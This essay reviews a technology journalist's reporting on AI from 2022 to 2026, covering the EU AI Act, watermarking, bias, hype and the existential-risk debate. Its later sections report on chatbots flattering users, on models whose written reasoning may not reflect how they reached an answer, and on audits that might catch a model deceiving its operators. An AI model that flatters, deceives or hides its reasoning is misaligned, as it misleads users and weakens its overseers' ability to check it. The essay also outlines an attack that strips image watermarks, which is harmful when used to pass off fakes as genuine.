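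Some governments have borrowed from the EU AI Act. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 that puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, and Colorado's law uses the EU's term "high-risk". Colorado later postponed its law, before the EU did the same.

The *de facto* effect is harder to judge. Marc Rotenberg, head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted in 2022 that American companies complying with the Act would also raise their standards for American consumers. No one can observe this effect for high-risk systems until the rules apply. The evidence for large models is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, and it would make little sense for them to assess a model's dangers for Europe alone. But a company that can leave Europe out of a launch doesn't need to adopt European rules elsewhere. Meta refused to sign the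 code, and a year earlier it had withheld new Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Heikkilä's prediction was conditional on the EU succeeding, and it is too early to judge because that is still undecided. But the postponement weakens the case for it, since other governments have less reason to copy rules that the EU itself was not ready to apply.

### The watermarking warning

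Heikkilä was more sceptical about labels. In her signed section of the January 2024 list, she called watermarks, the hidden signals that mark a file as AI-made, "still mostly voluntary and not completely foolproof". In March she warned that research on watermarking and detection lagged far behind what the Act would require.

The first half of her January remark is out of date in Europe, where marking is now compulsory, but the second half has held up. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented an attack called UnMarker. Many image watermarks add a faint pattern to the frequencies that make up a picture. UnMarker distorts those frequencies but leaves the picture looking much the same, and it does not need access to the detector or to know which watermark it is attacking. It cut the best detection rate among the schemes tested to 43 percent.

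Even watermarks that survive can do little good if nobody shows them to viewers. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording where media came from. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

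Watermarking has progressed. Google said in May 2025 that its SynthID watermark was in more than 10 billion pieces of content, and the company began testing a public detector. But SynthID identifies only content from systems that use it, and someone who wants to deceive people can choose an open-weight model and remove the watermarking step.

The best objection to Heikkilä's warning is that the Act requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". A company that uses the best available method could therefore comply even if a determined attacker can defeat it, so the gap between research and law is smaller than she implied. Her point still holds in a weaker form, because a reader who sees no label cannot conclude that a picture is genuine. She gave no date by which the research would catch up, so her warning can't be judged as a forecast, but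 it described the problem accurately in 2024 and still does in December 2026.

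## How her treatment of AI hype and risk developed, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Heikkilä wrote about AI mainly as a source of harm to particular people, and she treated excitement about human-level machines as a distraction. By the end of 2023 she still dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, but she gave those who feared it some credit for prompting lawmakers to act. Since she joined the Financial Times in January 2025 she has mostly written news reports, so her own opinions are much harder to see.

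### Her 2022 reporting on harms

Heikkilä began her May 2022 guide to the AI Act by writing, "It's a Wild West out there for artificial intelligence." She warned that unsupervised AI could ruin people financially, and added that women, marginalized groups and people of color often suffer most from its errors.

She had reported on one such case for Politico that March, in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms*. The Dutch tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. Officials wrongly ordered tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, to repay large sums. Heikkilä told the story through Chermaine Leysner, who was a student with three small children when she received a bill for more than €100,000.

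In December 2022 Heikkilä tried Lensa, a photo-editing app that had gone viral for turning selfies into fantasy portraits. In *The viral AI avatar app Lensa undressed me—without my consent* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), she reported that 16 of her 100 avatars were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualized poses. The app portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts and explorers. A white female colleague got far fewer sexualized images, while a colleague with Chinese heritage got results much like those of Heikkilä, who also has Asian heritage.

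Heikkilä then told the app that she was a man. Her new avatars wore clothes and stood in neutral poses, some in white coats that could have been a doctor's or a chef's. This comparison is the best evidence in the article because the person and the app were the same. A handful of testers can't show how often Lensa produced sexualized avatars of other women, but her explanation was plausible. The app relied on Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on pictures from the web, where sexualized images of women are common.

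Heikkilä next turned to text in a newsletter issue called *How AI-generated text is poisoning the internet*, where she called language models "confident bullshitters" and described a feedback loop. Companies train models on text from the web, including its falsehoods. People use those models to publish more text, some of it also false, which companies then collect to train the next models. Daphne Ippolito, a researcher at Google Brain, told her that training data guaranteed to be free of AI-generated text would become harder to find, and that it might be better to filter for quality than to train on the whole internet.

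Heikkilä based her argument on how companies build the models, not on measurements. Later experiments support part of it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described training a series of models, each largely on the output of the one before, and found that quality fell with each generation as rarer material dropped out. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse does not occur if developers keep the original human text and add the AI text to it. That is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up. Models have also improved greatly since 2022, so AI text in their training data has not ruined them. Whether readers now see more falsehoods is a separate question and much harder to measure.

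### Gato and the hype about general AI

Heikkilä's clearest early article on hype was about Gato, a model that DeepMind presented in May 2022. It could do 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, one of its creators, tweeted "The game is over!" and suggested that AI mostly needed bigger models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI at or above human level.

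In *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model*, Heikkilä argued that the excitement obscured a small but real advance. DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero could learn Go or chess, but had to forget one before learning the other. Gato learned many tasks at once, although it did them less well than specialized models. She asked two of de Freitas's co-authors on the Gato paper, Jackie Kay and Scott Reed, about his claim, and neither would endorse it. Kay compared such predictions to forecasting the stock market.

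Most of her other interviewees were critical. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of deep learning, complained of a "triumphalist culture" in the field. Emmanuel Kahembwe, a robotics researcher, said the hype drew money and attention away from other work. Vilas Dhar, who runs a charity that funds AI projects, said talk of AGI distracts people from problems they face today. Heikkilä was reporting a version of the distraction argument a year before the public debate about AI and extinction.

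She was right that Gato was a modest step, but the article has held up less well on AGI. She wrote that existing systems were "narrow", meaning they could do only restricted tasks "such as generate text". Generating text turned out to be a very broad ability, and models built around it now write software, solve mathematical problems and operate computers. De Freitas declared the game over too early, but he came closer than Marcus to anticipating what larger models would achieve. Some of the progress came from better training methods rather than size.

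### The December 2023 review

The debate over whether AI could cause human extinction reached the wider public in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google and began warning about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heikkilä was unimpressed by the warnings. In a June issue of The Algorithm, excerpted by the news site OODA Loop, she quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, as saying "Ghost stories are contagious", which Heikkilä thought summed up the matter "nicely".

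Her fullest statement came on 18 December 2023, in *Four trends that changed AI in 2023*. She began by saying that new tools and policies for holding AI companies to account gave her "a lot of hope", then discussed four lessons from the year.

Her first lesson was about hype. Generative AI had left the lab, but no application had become an overnight success. She called AI-powered search more of a dud than a killer app, with good reason. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife, and an error in an advertisement for Google's Bard had helped wipe about $100 billion off the company's market value. Her verdict on search didn't last. By July 2025, Google was reporting more than two billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, although it shows them by default, so the figure doesn't prove that people like them.

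The second lesson was that researchers still knew little about why language models behave as they do. Developers relied on quick fixes, such as blocking the word "placenta" in an image generator to prevent gore.

The third lesson was headed "AI doomerism went mainstream". Heikkilä called existential risk one of AI's "biggest memes" and "an ideology" with many champions in Silicon Valley. The first phrase echoed the headline of a June article by her colleague Will Douglas Heaven, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. Calling an idea a meme implies only that it spreads easily, whether or not it is true. "Ideology" is the stronger word, because it implies that people hold the belief for reasons other than evidence. Heikkilä did not argue against the hypothesis itself, that people might one day build an AI far smarter than humans, with grave consequences.

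She instead contrasted the views of two groups of experts. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, were worried. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, thought such fears "ridiculous" and the debate "unhinged". Joy Buolamwini, a researcher on bias in AI, said that hypothetical risks distract from harms that AI already causes.

This grouping hides a difference between the critics. LeCun expects that people will be able to build advanced AI that stays under control, so he thinks Hinton is wrong about the danger. Buolamwini's objection is about priorities, and someone could share it while believing that extinction is possible. In 2018, she and Timnit Gebru documented a present harm when they found that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women up to 35 percent of the time, against less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men.

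Heikkilä then conceded that attention to extreme harm had started important policy conversations and moved lawmakers around the world to act. The June excerpt does not include this concession.

Heikkilä's last lesson was that the days of the AI Wild West were over. A week earlier, in her report on the political agreement on the AI Act, she had called the sector "currently a Wild West". The earlier statement was more accurate because the Act was not yet law, though the later one can be defended as a description of where policy was heading.

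### Whether long-term fears crowd out present harms

Pineau gave Heikkilä a precise version of the distraction argument for the June newsletter. People discussing risk rationally usually multiply the probability of an outcome by the harm it would do. Pineau said that people who worry about extinction in effect treat that harm as infinite. Any probability above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, and no ordinary harm can compete for attention.

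That is a good objection to anyone who treats the harm as infinite, but the case for concern doesn't require that. If AI had a 0.1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be eight million lives, which is very large but can be compared with the toll of other problems. The dispute is then about whether 0.1 percent is a reasonable estimate, which the calculation can't settle.

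In Scientific American in August 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused AI companies of using talk of existential risk to steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios. The companies do have an interest in rules that cover future machines but don't restrict current products. But that motive can't explain the warnings about existential risk from Hinton, who left Google, or Bengio, an academic.

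In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie raised the worry about distraction and also argued that extinction was unlikely. They said AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep humanity alive. This argument is weaker the more of that work machines can do.

Brauner and Chan (2023) replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that society can address both kinds of risk and that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. A single outside audit, for example, can reveal both that a model discriminates against job applicants and that it deceives its operators. But work on the two kinds of risk still competes to some extent for limited budgets and legislative time.

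Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich later tested part of the distraction argument. In their survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading headlines about catastrophic AI risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion, so they can't rule out distraction among legislators or research funders. But they do undermine the simplest version of the argument, which assumes that people who worry more about one risk must worry less about another.

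The EU postponed its high-risk rules but not those for general-purpose models. This is weak evidence for Buolamwini's view that fear of extinction drew attention away from present harms, because lawmakers had other reasons for the delay.

### Her writing in 2024

Heikkilä continued to focus on present harms in her last full year at MIT Technology Review. In January, after sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X, she wrote *Three ways we can fight deepfake porn*, which recommended watermarks, tools that protect images from AI editing, and regulation. In July she reviewed the voluntary promises that AI companies had made to the White House a year earlier and found progress on security testing and watermarking but little on transparency or accountability.

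For *An AI startup made a hyperrealistic deepfake of me that's so good it's scary* (April 2024), Synthesia, a London company that sells AI presenters for corporate videos, recorded her face and voice. She was again the test subject, as in the Lensa article, but where Lensa had produced a crude stereotype, Synthesia, with her consent, produced a double good enough to make her worry about how people would tell real video from fake. Her judgment of what the technology could do had clearly changed as it improved.

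She remained sceptical about AI's economic value. In an August newsletter, *Here's how people are actually using AI*, she wrote that most of the promised productivity gains had not materialized and that people were forming relationships with chatbots instead. She cited an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most popular use. These users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so they may not be typical. None of these articles shows her moving toward the fears of Hinton and Bengio.

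### At the Financial Times

Several of her Financial Times stories are about what AI companies know about their own products and how much they disclose. In April 2025 she and Stephen Morris reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish work that might help competitors. Her June story, *The struggle to get inside how AI models really work*, was about the step-by-step reasoning that newer models write out before they answer. Developers can read this text but can't be sure that it reflects how the model reached its answer. In the story she returned to a problem from her 2023 review, in much more technical detail.

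Another June story, *The problem of AI chatbots telling people what they want to hear*, was about flattery. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the models learn to agree. Matthew Nour, a psychiatrist and AI researcher at Oxford, told her that users think they are consulting an objective guide but are looking into a "distorted mirror". She also reported what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were doing about it.

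She came closest to returning to the subject of hype in a joint analysis of what S&P 500 companies say about AI, republished by The Irish Times as *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025). The reporters used AI tools to find and sort mentions of AI in annual filings and earnings call transcripts, then checked the results. Over 12 months, 374 of the companies mentioned AI on earnings calls, and 87 percent of the calls were entirely positive. The filings were gloomier, with more than half of the S&P 500 naming cybersecurity as an AI risk in 2024. The next most common worry was that their own AI projects would fail. The benefits companies expected, such as higher productivity, were mostly vague. Coca-Cola spoke excitedly about AI on a call but used it mainly to make a television commercial.

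US law requires companies to disclose risks, but not benefits, in these filings, so some of this imbalance would appear with any new technology. The Irish Times version acknowledges that filings are more cautious than sales pitches. The change since 2022 is more informative, because fewer companies were positive about AI even though more were discussing it. Companies that sell to data centers, such as the equipment maker Caterpillar, reported the clearest gains.

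In January 2026 the Financial Times published Heikkilä's lunch interview with LeCun, who was leaving Meta to start a company. He told her that large language models are a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. She had already cited him in 2022 as a doubter of AGI and in 2023 as a critic of claims about existential risk. Reporting his opinions at length in an interview doesn't mean that she shares them.

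### Whether she changed her mind

Her tone changed after January 2025 mostly because the format did. The Algorithm was a personal newsletter, and even her news articles for MIT Technology Review contained remarks such as "That's a shame". Financial Times news reports normally attribute opinions to the people interviewed. Her more neutral stories about AI safety and the S&P 500 analysis therefore don't show whether she now takes the risk of extinction more seriously.

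The two newsletters from 2023 make a better comparison, because she wrote both in the same format within six months. In June she endorsed the remark about ghost stories, and in December she credited the same fears with useful political effects. Her view of the debate's consequences had changed, but she gave no sign of thinking extinction more likely.

Some people who build AI have since become more alarmed. According to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" and complained that concern about AI rises and falls with fashion. That September, IBTimes UK's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits* (2026) covered a resignation that came with a warning of possible human extinction by 2030.

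Heikkilä does not appear to have publicly withdrawn or revised what she wrote about existential risk in 2023. The nearest thing to a retraction came in January 2025, when MIT Technology Review admitted that her forecast about election deepfakes was wrong, but that forecast concerned a present harm, which she had overestimated.
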